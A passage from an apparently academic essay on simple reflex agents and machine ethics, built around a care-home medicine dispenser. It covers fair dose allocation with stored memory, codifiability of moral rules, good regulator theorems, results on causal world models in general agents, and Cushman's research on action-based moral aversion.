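Whether the cart has a memory depends on where we draw its boundary, as with the thermostat. *My Brain is Full* (2013) makes the general point that a policy with a fixed number of memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which the memory is part of the world. So reflex agents may still be able to keep promises, but the same-percept argument shows that someone or something must record the relevant part of the past as a mark they can perceive in the present.

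The care home could add a "tell the family" bit to each patient's record. The dispenser would then keep every promise that the staff had recorded correctly, but it would break a promise whenever a clerk had set the wrong bit.

### One dose a day for two patients

Fairness is the clearest example of what a single stored bit can do. Suppose a machine hands out one dose of a scarce medicine each day for four days. Ann and Ben need it equally, and the machine has the same percept every day.

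With a fixed rule, the same patient gets all four doses. If the machine tosses a fair coin each day, six of the 16 equally likely sequences give each patient two doses. If it can store one bit recording who got the last dose, it can alternate.

| Policy | Chance of 4–0 | Chance of 3–1 | Chance of 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair coin each day | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| One stored bit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

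The percentages for the coin include results that favour either patient. Each patient gets two doses on average, and most people would think a coin toss fair if there were only one dose. Tossing a coin each day is less satisfactory over several days. If Ben loses the first three tosses, his chance on the fourth day is still one half, although he now seems to have a stronger claim than Ann.

More days don't solve the problem. Over 100 days, the coin will probably give each patient close to half the doses, but the chance of an exact tie falls to about 8 per cent. The average gap between the patients grows from 1.5 doses to about 8. With alternation, the gap never exceeds one dose.

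A calendar would also help. If the machine could read the date, it could give the dose to Ann on odd dates and to Ben on even ones while remaining a reflex agent, although Ann would get one more dose than Ben in months with 31 days.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a problem with the same structure to show how much reward a memoryless agent can lose. The problem has two actions and two states, which the agent can't tell apart. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action incurs a penalty of R and leaves the agent where it is. The state can represent which patient is due the dose. If the machine gives the dose to the right patient, the other patient is due next. Otherwise, the same patient is still due.

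Singh and colleagues count a reward one step later as worth γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. An agent that knew the state could earn R every time, for a total of

R/(1 − γ)

An agent with a fixed response can at best be right once and then wrong for ever, which gives a total of

R − γR/(1 − γ)

The difference is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R increases. Choosing with a fair coin earns zero on average. Alternating produces at most one mistake, at the start, but as Singh and colleagues point out, it requires memory of how much time has passed.

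The loss in this example is unlimited only because the stakes are unlimited. The example therefore shows that a memoryless agent's loss isn't guaranteed to be small, but not that it is usually large.

### Fairness over time

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness in a series of decisions is often "non-Markovian", meaning that it can't be assessed from the present state and action alone. They imagine two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines in four monthly shipments. One sends 20,000 to country A in each of the first two months and 20,000 to country B in each of the last two. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Both countries end up with 40,000, but the second plan seems fairer because people in country B don't have to wait two months for protection.

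Their definitions of fairness differ in when each person's or country's outcome is assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness is assessed at points that depend on events, such as each time another million vaccines have gone out. Giving Ann and Ben two doses in a row each is as fair in the long term as alternating between them, but it is less fair by the anytime standard because Ben is two doses behind after the second day. It also needs more memory, since the machine must track its place in a four-day cycle instead of a two-day one.

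Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory can keep track of how everyone is doing if and only if two conditions hold. Each person's standing must have only finitely many possible values, and a finite-state machine must be able to work out the current values by reading through the history. Running totals that can grow for ever don't meet the first condition. But an agent can sometimes act fairly without being able to calculate how fair it has been. For example, an agent with one bit of memory can keep Ann's and Ben's totals within a dose of each other for ever, although no finite memory could store those totals.

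In one experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, a simulated shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and a server chooses which of five customers gets it. Each customer is at the counter 80 per cent of the time, and the doughnut is wasted if the server picks someone who is absent. The researchers trained servers with different kinds of memory, such as a full count of past doughnuts, or a count that went back to zero whenever all the customers had received the same number. The best learner used the full count and, after each real step, also practised by working out what would have happened if the customers had received different numbers of doughnuts so far.

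These experiments don't measure memory's own contribution to fairness, because Alamdari and colleagues didn't train a server without memory. The case for memory rests on their theoretical argument and on examples like Ann and Ben. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, is also a real example, because its allocation method took past allocations as an input.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a bounded memory in which older benefits count for less. If each dose counts for 90 per cent of what it did the day before, even a patient who gets one every day will never have a total above 10. Discounting makes fair policies easier to learn, but the machine also gradually loses its record of old injustices. After four weeks, a dose would count for only about 5 per cent of its original value, so a patient who missed out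 last year would have almost no claim to extra doses now.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

Even when no memoryless policy is perfect, designers may want the best one available. Finding it is hard in general. In 1994 the computer scientist Michael Littman showed that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy reaches a given target is NP-complete, a result described in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011). We can check a proposed policy quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a good one and avoids an extremely rapid increase in running time as the problem grows. With the dispenser's eight percepts and four actions, we could try all 65,536 policies. With 20 percepts, there would be over a trillion.

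The problem is hard because the rows of the table affect one another. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, explain that changing the agent's response at one stage changes which situations produce its later percepts. For example, if designers make the dispenser withhold more doses, more of the patients with a dose due will have missed an earlier one, and the best response to "dose due" may change. An ethics committee therefore can't always approve a table one row at a time. It may need to consider how the whole policy affects the people who keep encountering it.

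van Zuijlen and Antunes deal with this by changing the policy for one moment at a time and then recalculating. The policy never gets worse, but it may stop improving before it is the best possible. Their method also lets the table differ from one moment to the next, so the agent must at least have a clock.

Memoryless policies can do reasonably well in practice. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a large set of test problems in which another team's memoryless policies came within 20 per cent of the best possible score in 60 per cent of cases. But a policy can score well overall and still have a serious moral failing. For example, a policy that gave every dose to Ann would prevent as much waste of medicine as one that alternated.

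### The size of the table

If the percept included every morally relevant fact, the agent would not need memory, but its table might be too large. A table for n yes/no features needs 2ⁿ rows. The dispenser's three features need eight rows, while 20 features would need 1,048,576. If the response also depended on the previous percept, a machine with 20 features would need a row for every pair of percepts, which is more than a trillion rows.

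A universal plan, a term coined by Marcel Schoppers, is a table that lists in advance what an agent should do in every situation it might meet, so the agent only has to look up its current situation. The idea was popular in robotics, but Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if we ignore the work of filling it in. Ginsberg concluded that an agent should observe its situation and think before it acts.

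*On the Size of Reactive Plans* reports that he based this on a counting argument. In a simple version, an agent with n yes/no features and two actions has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables, and each takes 2ⁿ bits to write out in full. There are too few short descriptions to cover every table, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Almost every table for 20 features is therefore about a million bits long however we write it.

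The argument is sound for tables chosen at random, but Schoppers replied that planning problems have structure. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) described a system, Blockhead, that efficiently solved a problem Ginsberg had thought infeasible for universal plans. The same point applies to moral rules. "If there is an allergy flag, lock the drawer" covers half the dispenser's rows. If the machine had 20 features, the rule would cover 524,288 rows without getting longer.

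A large table isn't a problem if a few rules can generate it. Ethicists have long asked whether a few rules could generate all of morality.

### Whether anyone can write morality down

Codifiability is the claim that a finite set of rules can state what morality requires. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued against it. He thought that if you wrote down your moral outlook as rules and applied them mechanically, you would inevitably meet cases where the result seemed wrong to you. On his view, a kind person knows how to act because she sees what a situation calls for, and no list of rules could replace that ability.

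Jonathan Dancy objects that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and not in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to give it back to him. But if you find out that he stole it from a library, it may be no reason at all. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, a position called particularism.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts. For example, we could hold that the pleasure an action gives counts in its favour unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering. Pleasure then counts in some cases and not in others, as Dancy says such facts can, but the principle still fits in one sentence. This seems right, since "Return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it" is no harder to write down than many rules people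 put into machines.

If a machine has a finite set of possible percepts, its best policy can always be codified, because a table that assigns an action to each percept is a finite set of rules. This holds even if, as Dancy could answer, there will always be another exception. If particularists are right, the problem lies in the percepts, because however many features the designers include, some feature they left out could change what the machine should do. Two situations would then give the same percept but call for different actions, so particularism provides unlimited examples for the same-percept argument.

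How serious this is depends on how often the missing features change the right response. If they do so in one case in ten thousand, a fixed rule needn't be wrong more often than that, and it may still do better than a tired nurse. McDowell's argument shows at most that a rule will sometimes fail, without establishing how often.

Brad Hooker gives a reason to favour simple rules in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his version of rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted it. Teaching a code to each new generation takes time and effort, so the best code can't be too long or complicated. People also need to be able to predict what others will do. Machines don't have to learn rules as children do, but people who live with machines still benefit when the machines behave predictably.

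Even if Hooker is right, much of his code wouldn't fit a reflex agent. It tells people to keep their promises, which requires memory or a record, and to prevent disasters, which usually requires prediction. Both rules are easy to write down, so even a short rule can require more than the present percept to follow.

### Reasons in if–then form

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, John Hooker and Kim seem to link moral reasons to condition–action rules. They hold that an action, unlike mere behaviour, always rests on reasons, and so has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which is easy to program into a machine. They call this conditional an action plan and write it C ⇒ A, where C is the set of reasons and A is the action.

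In their example, someone in a shop steals a watch because he would like a new one and can get away with it. To test his plan, we ask whether he could rationally believe that his reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He couldn't, because the shop would lock its watches away and he would no longer get away with it. Hooker and Kim write the test for an agent a as

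◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. The last part means that everyone who has the reasons acts on them.

The test works only if people state their reasons honestly. An ambulance driver is late for a meeting with his boss, so he turns on his siren although there is no emergency. If his plan applied only to meetings with his boss in heavy traffic, it might pass, because such cases are rare and the city might never crack down. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that being on time is important, and that more general plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require each plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning, which we can determine only by asking what he would do in other situations.

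Suppose the dispenser's designers make it ring the emergency bell whenever a patient refuses a dose, because nurses answer that bell faster than an ordinary call. If every machine in the home used the emergency bell for routine matters, nurses would stop hurrying, so the plan fails the test. Other designers might install the same circuit because they believe every refusal is a real emergency, and their plan might pass. Both machines follow the rule "if the patient refuses, ring the emergency bell". The rule specifies when to ring the bell but not the reason for ringing it, and the test applies to the reason.

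To run the test, an agent needs beliefs about what other agents would do, how people would react to them, and what it would do itself in other situations. A reflex agent has no such beliefs. Hooker and Kim accept this, since they treat the human programmer as the agent and leave the testing to her. They hope researchers will one day build a simple artificial world in which every agent has an exactly defined plan, so that a machine could do the testing. But the machine would still have to compare its own plan with everyone else's, which goes well beyond responding to a percept.

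A plan that passes may also be unsuitable for a reflex agent. Hooker and Kim discuss one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. The Andersons thought that notifying the supervisor would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because notifying him doesn't by itself stop her from doing anything she plans to do. This seems too quick, since people can reasonably want to control who knows about their medicines. Hooker and Kim do agree that notifying him would be wrong if she would lose privileges as a result, unless she had given informed consent to the arrangement. They propose a rule that the system should tell the supervisor if a patient has consented to notification and hasn't taken her medicine on time.

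A rule that depends on a patient's consent is a good if–then rule, but she may have given that consent months ago. A reflex agent can follow the rule only if somebody has recorded her consent and the record is part of the agent's present input. The agent also has to rely on the staff to make sure she understood what she was agreeing to.

### Requirements that do fit

If its sensors are reliable, a reflex agent can meet several kinds of moral requirement:

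- **Flat prohibitions with observable triggers.** The dispenser must not release a dose while the allergy flag is up, and a saw must not keep turning when it touches skin.
- **Limits on a single act.** A cash machine can refuse any single withdrawal above a fixed amount by reflex, but a daily limit requires a running total.
- **Respect for choices that people make now.** Examples are refusing a dose and pressing a stop button.
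- **Duties to people whatever their past.** A car should stop for whoever is on the crossing, including someone who has just robbed a bank.
- **Ignoring irrelevant facts.** A machine with no input for a patient's wealth can't favour the rich directly, although it may do so indirectly if another input goes with wealth.
- **Equal chances.** An agent that can randomise can give two people the same chance of a dose, but it can't make up for earlier bad luck.
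- **Caution when one action is always acceptable.** If calling a nurse is permissible in every situation that might lie behind a percept, the machine can safely do that.
- **Duties from the past that someone has recorded.** Promises, earlier consent and turns all fit if an accurate mark of them is part of the percept.

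## Whether dependable conduct in new situations requires a model of the world

The dispenser's table covers every percept the machine can receive, but its designers filled in the rows with one care home in mind. In a different ward, the same percept may call for a different action. A nurse who moved there could work out what to do from her knowledge of medicines and patients. It isn't obvious whether every agent that copes with such changes needs this kind of knowledge, or whether good enough reflexes would do. Roboticists were arguing about this in the 1980s, and several theorems now bear on it.

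### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks built robots that kept no detailed description of their surroundings, although researchers in traditional AI expected a robot to keep one and plan with it. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks 1991), he divides a robot into "activity producers" that run in parallel. Each connects sensing directly to action, and they communicate very little with one another. He reports that a series of these robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

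One of them, Herbert, wandered along corridors and collected empty cans. According to the blog A History of AI, its modules sent each other no messages and responded only to what the sensors detected. In such designs, the lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and further layers add skills such as following walls. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. The robot doesn't have to remember where a desk is, because it will sense the desk when it gets close.

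He rejected the detailed description that traditional AI required, along with explicit representations of goals, but not every kind of internal model. In a later passage that Jordanous (2020) quotes in a history of the paper, he complains that critics had misread him, and allows "representations which are partial models of the world".

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same volume with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh 1991). He agrees that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, because a creature whose senses pick out the right features can cope with fairly complicated surroundings. But he thinks there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do, and argues that perception, learning and control all need representations.

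Reflexes suit Herbert's task because the can is in front of the robot when it has to act. A nurse who orders extra insulin on Thursday because the pharmacy closes for the weekend is responding to a shortage that doesn't exist yet. An engineer could give a robot a reflex for this ("if it is Thursday and stock is low, order more"), but only because the engineer foresaw the weekend closure. The reflex wouldn't help if a flood were about to close the pharmacy on a Tuesday.

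Brooks's robots show that reflexes can accomplish a surprising amount, but no number of working robots could show that a model is never necessary. Examples like the insulin order can't show that a model is sometimes necessary either, because without a proof that no reflex would work, someone might still think of a cleverer one.

### Every good regulator

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated their conclusion in their title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as the part of a cow's brain that controls body temperature.

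They write S for the set of events in the system, R for the set of the regulator's responses and Z for the set of outcomes that the two jointly produce. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. They assume that the events in S occur with stable frequencies and that the regulator's response can depend on the event. They then prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function

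h: S → R

that assigns one response to each event.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. By using one response slightly more often and the other slightly less, it could make the more common outcome even more common. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one without changing the result.

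This proof doesn't require a regulator to predict anything. A function from events to responses is only a lookup table, like the dispenser's eight rows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the function could even assign the same action to every event, and they don't count a fixed policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

By Conant and Ashby's measure, a regulator is better when its outcomes are more constant, whether or not they are good. A dispenser with its drawer welded shut would be optimal, because the patient would never get medicine and the entropy of the outcome would be zero.

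Conant and Ashby are more careful in the text of their paper than in its title. They admit that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. They also say that "model" can be defined in so many ways that a suitable definition could make almost any claim true, including their title.

Their discussion of the cow is more useful here than the theorem. If a stream of icy air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The cow can do this without foresight because it responds to the cause of the problem instead of waiting for the effect. The allergy flag lets the dispenser do the same. A reflex agent can prevent a harm it cannot predict, as long as its sensors detect the cause.

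### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They consider an agent with internal state x in an environment with state y, where time moves in steps and nothing happens by chance. An observer chooses a set G of satisfactory combinations (x, y), such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set K that the agent and its environment never leave once in it.

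For each internal state x, the observer can then define

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}

and treat the agent as believing that the environment is in one of the states in B(x). Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs change consistently with its actions and sensor readings, and always imply that its goal is met. The main idea is that the agent and environment never leave K, so after each step the true state of the environment is still among those that the agent's new "belief" allows. Since K lies inside G, every belief also implies success.

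This theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its one belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with each clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers always begin by building a model.

A simple reflex agent falls between the doorstop and the detective. If we treat its latest percept as its internal state, an observer can attribute one belief to it for each percept. When a patient presses the refusal button, the dispenser "believes" that the ward is in one of the states consistent with a refusal. McCarthy claimed about as much for the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say that such beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

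The theorem also concerns one environment at a time. An agent can regulate one ward perfectly and fail in the next, where there may be no set K for it to stay in. We need a different kind of theorem to find out what an agent needs to do well in many environments.

### Adapting to a changed ward

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove one. A causal model, as they use the term, specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so that someone can use it to predict the effects of interfering with any of them. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how far its average score falls below the best possible. The theorem has three main assumptions:

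- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its score depends on. For example, diagnosing an infection doesn't give the patient one.
- The best policy depends on how the environment works, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent keeps its regret low after any "local" change to any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters one variable without reference to the others, as when someone cures every infection on a ward. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

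Given these assumptions, Richens and Everitt show how to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the score from the agent's policies alone. The model is perfect if the agent is. If the agent has a small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss some weak causal links. The result holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one in which a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average.

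The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a machine decides whether to alert a doctor to a possible infection, knowing only which ward the patient is on. A correct alert is worth 4, a false alarm costs 1, and staying silent scores 0. The machine should send an alert if the chance of infection is above 1/5. Now suppose a new treatment cures each infected patient with probability q, and we ask what the machine would do for different values of q. If it stops sending alerts when q reaches 0.6, the original chance of infection p must satisfy

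(1 − 0.6) × p = 1/5

so p is 1/2. We have learned how common infection was from the machine's decisions alone. If we ask the same questions about a ward where every patient has a catheter, we also learn how much catheters contribute to infection.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who transfers to a ward whose patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment by making random decisions, so to do well immediately, she needs to know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. They say that a medical AI with the same ability would need a similar causal model.

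But the theorem requires an agent to cope with an enormous range of changes. A machine that works well on three kinds of ward might just have a separate table for each. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less causal knowledge, but still some. The first assumption also fits the dispenser poorly, because whether it gives a dose today affects the patient's condition tomorrow. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly for simplicity and think the proof could do without it.

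### Many goals and many steps

In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

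Let p be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that we can calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most about 6 percentage points for an agent that can manage goals of depth 101. For an agent that can manage only depth 2, the limit is about 60 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

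Their method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot sometimes manages to open a stiff door. We give it a choice between two goals: press a red button and then open the door on at most k of ten attempts, or press a green button and then open it on more than k. The button it presses indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve. If a perfect agent presses green for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, its chance of opening the door on each attempt must be between about 65 and 74 per cent. The theorem only requires the agent to be competent at a fairly small set of these either-or goals.

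Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.17 to 0.03 as the agents had more training and the questions involved deeper goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, these agents already planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model. Only the theorem supports the claim that an agent built without a model would have to acquire one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and to less general agents.

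*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for many different things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues prove only that a competent agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan. A lookup table with a row for every combination of state and goal could meet their conditions if someone had filled it in well enough. It would contain a model of the world much as a tide table contains information about the moon. So the theorem doesn't rule out an enormous reflex agent, provided its percepts include the goal. It does imply that whatever filled in the table had to get the information about transition probabilities from somewhere.

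The two theorems also differ in what an agent must know. Suppose drowsiness and unsteadiness always appear together in a care home. An agent can plan for many different goals there without knowing which causes the other. If the home starts giving everyone a stimulant that prevents drowsiness, the agent will need to know whether the patients are still likely to fall. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

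### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect at all these goals, its policy is consistent with any single transition probability being anything from 0 to 1.

In an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. We can't rule out from a myopic agent's choices that it is in such an environment, so we can't infer from them how likely anything is. At most, we learn that no other action would have been more likely to achieve the goal. The agent doesn't need to know more than that either, and it can know that much without knowing how likely success is.

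"Myopic" describes only how far ahead an agent's goals reach, so myopic agents aren't exactly the same as simple reflex agents. A thermostat is a reflex agent, yet it can keep a room warm all winter, which takes thousands of steps. But it has only one goal, and the theorem about models applies only to agents that are competent at many. The dispenser is even closer to the myopic case, since most of what we want it to do takes only a moment. When a patient refuses a dose, the drawer has to stay shut, and the dispenser doesn't need to represent the chance that a nurse will come or what she will do.

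So the dispenser can behave perfectly in its own ward without any model, and neither theorem by Richens and his co-authors implies otherwise.

### What ethics would have to demand

These theorems are about competence, and they apply whatever the agent is trying to achieve. A poisoner who wanted to succeed on every kind of ward would need much the same causal model as a good doctor. A causal model therefore isn't enough to make an agent ethical, as the harmful version of Winfield's robot also showed.

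The theorems support a claim about ethics only if we add the premise that ethics demands near-optimal results across a very wide range of changes, or success at many different multi-step goals. A consequentialist may well accept this premise, since on that view what we should do depends on what will happen, which varies from place to place. The premise also seems to hold for a duty to prevent disasters, at least if the duty covers disasters that nobody has listed in advance.

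Other moral requirements can be met without a model of the world. If the only requirement were never to release a dose while the allergy flag was up, the dispenser would satisfy it in every ward. Richens and Everitt's second assumption fails here, because the same policy is best everywhere. Even a requirement that extends over many days may need no prediction, since one stored bit is enough to share doses fairly between Ann and Ben.

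The premise is also very demanding for people. No nurse would make nearly the best decision after every possible change to every variable on her ward, but we don't conclude that nurses are incapable of ethics. We expect a nurse to handle common changes well, and to notice when a situation is beyond her ability and ask for help. That takes some causal knowledge, but the theorems don't show how much.

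### The dispenser in a new place

In the care home, the dispenser depends on several facts that its designers took for granted. Allergies are the main reason the medicine might be dangerous, the patients are adults who can decide for themselves, and a nurse comes when the machine calls. Suppose the home closes and somebody sells the dispenser to a buyer the designers never thought of.

| New place | What is different | What the dispenser does | Is this right? |
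|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ward | Patients take a blood thinner, which makes the aspirin in the drawer dangerous for many of them | Dispenses, because nobody is allergic | No |
| Children's ward | A four-year-old refuses an antibiotic | Holds the dose and calls a nurse | Probably, since the nurse can talk to the child and his parents |
| Remote clinic | Nobody is on duty at night | Holds or locks, and calls a nurse | Not if the patient urgently needs help |

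On the children's ward, the dispenser does the right thing although the reason for its rule no longer applies. The designers wanted to respect an adult's decision, but holding the dose and calling a nurse happens to be a sensible response to a child as well. Cautious rules often work outside the cases they were written for. At the remote clinic, however, the cautious action fails, because it was safe only if someone would answer the call. The passage of time can also make a rule fail, as it did for the Goodman agent.

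Richens and Everitt's theorem is about cases like the heart ward. To see that the aspirin has become dangerous, someone has to know how the two drugs interact. That person could be a pharmacist, who could have the flag go up for interactions as well as allergies. The dispenser would then work well on the ward with the same eight rows.

If the pharmacist could do this successfully for almost any ward, the pharmacist and the dispenser together would behave like the robust agent in the theorem. The theorem would then imply that the pair had a good causal model, but nearly all of it would be in the pharmacist's head. Dependable conduct in new situations may therefore require a model, but not necessarily one in the machine.

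This arrangement works only if the pharmacist knows the dispenser has moved. In case nobody tells her, the designers could add an input for the ward's code and a rule that locks the drawer if the code isn't on an approved list. The machine would still be a reflex agent, and it would no longer give aspirin to people on blood thinners. It would also withhold medicine from every patient on the new ward who could safely take it, until somebody who understood the ward approved the code.

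## Fixed responses in human morality and in current AI systems

A nurse keeps some fixed responses when she moves to a new ward. If a patient shouts "stop" just as she is about to inject him, she pulls the needle away and only then works out what he meant. If her automatic response has ethical content, the dispenser's response can't lack it merely because it is automatic.

Psychologists disagree about how much of human morality consists of fixed responses. Some of the evidence is good, but some of the most famous findings have held up badly.

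### Values stored on actions

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people think it is right to flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Far fewer think it is right to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it, although this also kills one person and saves five.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, proposes that people have two ways of deciding. One attaches value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, while the other attaches value directly to actions, such as hitting. An influential earlier explanation was that pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction, which competes with reasoning about the numbers. Cushman thinks this is the wrong contrast, because anyone who wants to save the five must care about them as well as count them,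 and anyone who recoils from pushing must have taken in a good deal about how the harm would happen.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A model-based learner builds a model of what each action leads to and searches it for the best plan. A model-free learner stores only a number for each action in each situation, and adjusts that number after acting:

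Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and V(s′) is the highest stored value in the next situation. The fraction α controls how fast the program learns.

In Cushman's example, an agent moves through a grid of numbered squares, with a reward just east of square 24. Suppose the reward is 10, α is 1/2, and every stored value starts at zero. The first time the agent moves east from square 24, the value of that move rises to 5. When it later moves from square 23 to square 24, it gets no reward, but a move worth 5 is available there, so the value of moving east from 23 rises to 2.5. After enough practice, the agent can follow the stored values to the reward, although it has no record of where any move leads.

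If such an agent stops learning and can always detect which square it is in, it is a simple reflex agent. It looks up that square and takes the action with the highest number.

Experiments with rats show the difference between the two systems. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove the rat, feed it until it is full, and return it to the lever. Sometimes the rat starts pressing again, which makes sense if it has attached a value to pressing and not to the food it expects. In other conditions it behaves more as if it expects food and doesn't want any, so rats probably have both systems.

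Children could learn not to hit people the way the rat learned to press the lever. When they hit someone, the victim cries and an adult scolds them, so hitting acquires a negative value. But with this kind of learning, the wrong action can also acquire a negative value. Suppose a trainee nurse truthfully tells a patient that his test results are late, and he bursts into tears because of a phone call he got just before she came in. If she were a purely model-free learner, his tears would make her a little less honest.

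Cushman also uses stored values to explain why people usually think it worse to give somebody poison than to withhold an antidote. If someone does nothing, there is no action for the value to attach to. This explanation needs a further assumption about people, because a program can store a value for doing nothing as easily as for any action. Winfield's robot, for example, rates standing still alongside its other options.

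### Pretending to hurt someone

If people attach value to actions, a violent action should feel bad even when they know it will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 people in *Simulating Murder* (2012). One group performed five pretend attacks, such as firing a disabled handgun in a research assistant's face and hitting a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform them. A third group performed nonviolent actions that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife.

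The researchers measured how strongly people's blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance tends to increase under stress. The table shows the average change from each person's resting level, in the researchers' units.

| Group | While waiting to act or watch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

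These results leave out one person who refused to perform any of the actions and 33 others whose measurements were unusable. The difference was already present before the first action, when the average increase was about 90 for people about to attack and about 30 in each of the other groups.

People who watched reacted less strongly than those who attacked, which suggests that performing the action was itself unpleasant. If people were reacting to the thought of a victim's pain, both groups should have reacted equally strongly. However, both groups reported about the same increase in bad feelings. The harmless actions also weren't done to anyone, so part of the difference may reflect the awkwardness of pointing a gun at a stranger.

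Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to study the same question. As Cushman describes this work, people rated how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play, a violent action without a victim, or about seeing a footballer break his leg, an injury they didn't cause. Their dislike of the action strongly predicted whether they would condemn harming one person to save several, even when the tests were two years apart, while their dislike of the injury was a weak predictor at best.

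This kind of aversion protects people only from harms that look or feel like harms. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order, or pressing a button that releases a bomb, involves no movement that people associate with a victim's distress. The dispenser has the same weakness on the heart ward, where the aspirin is dangerous but the flag is not raised.

### When the systems disagree

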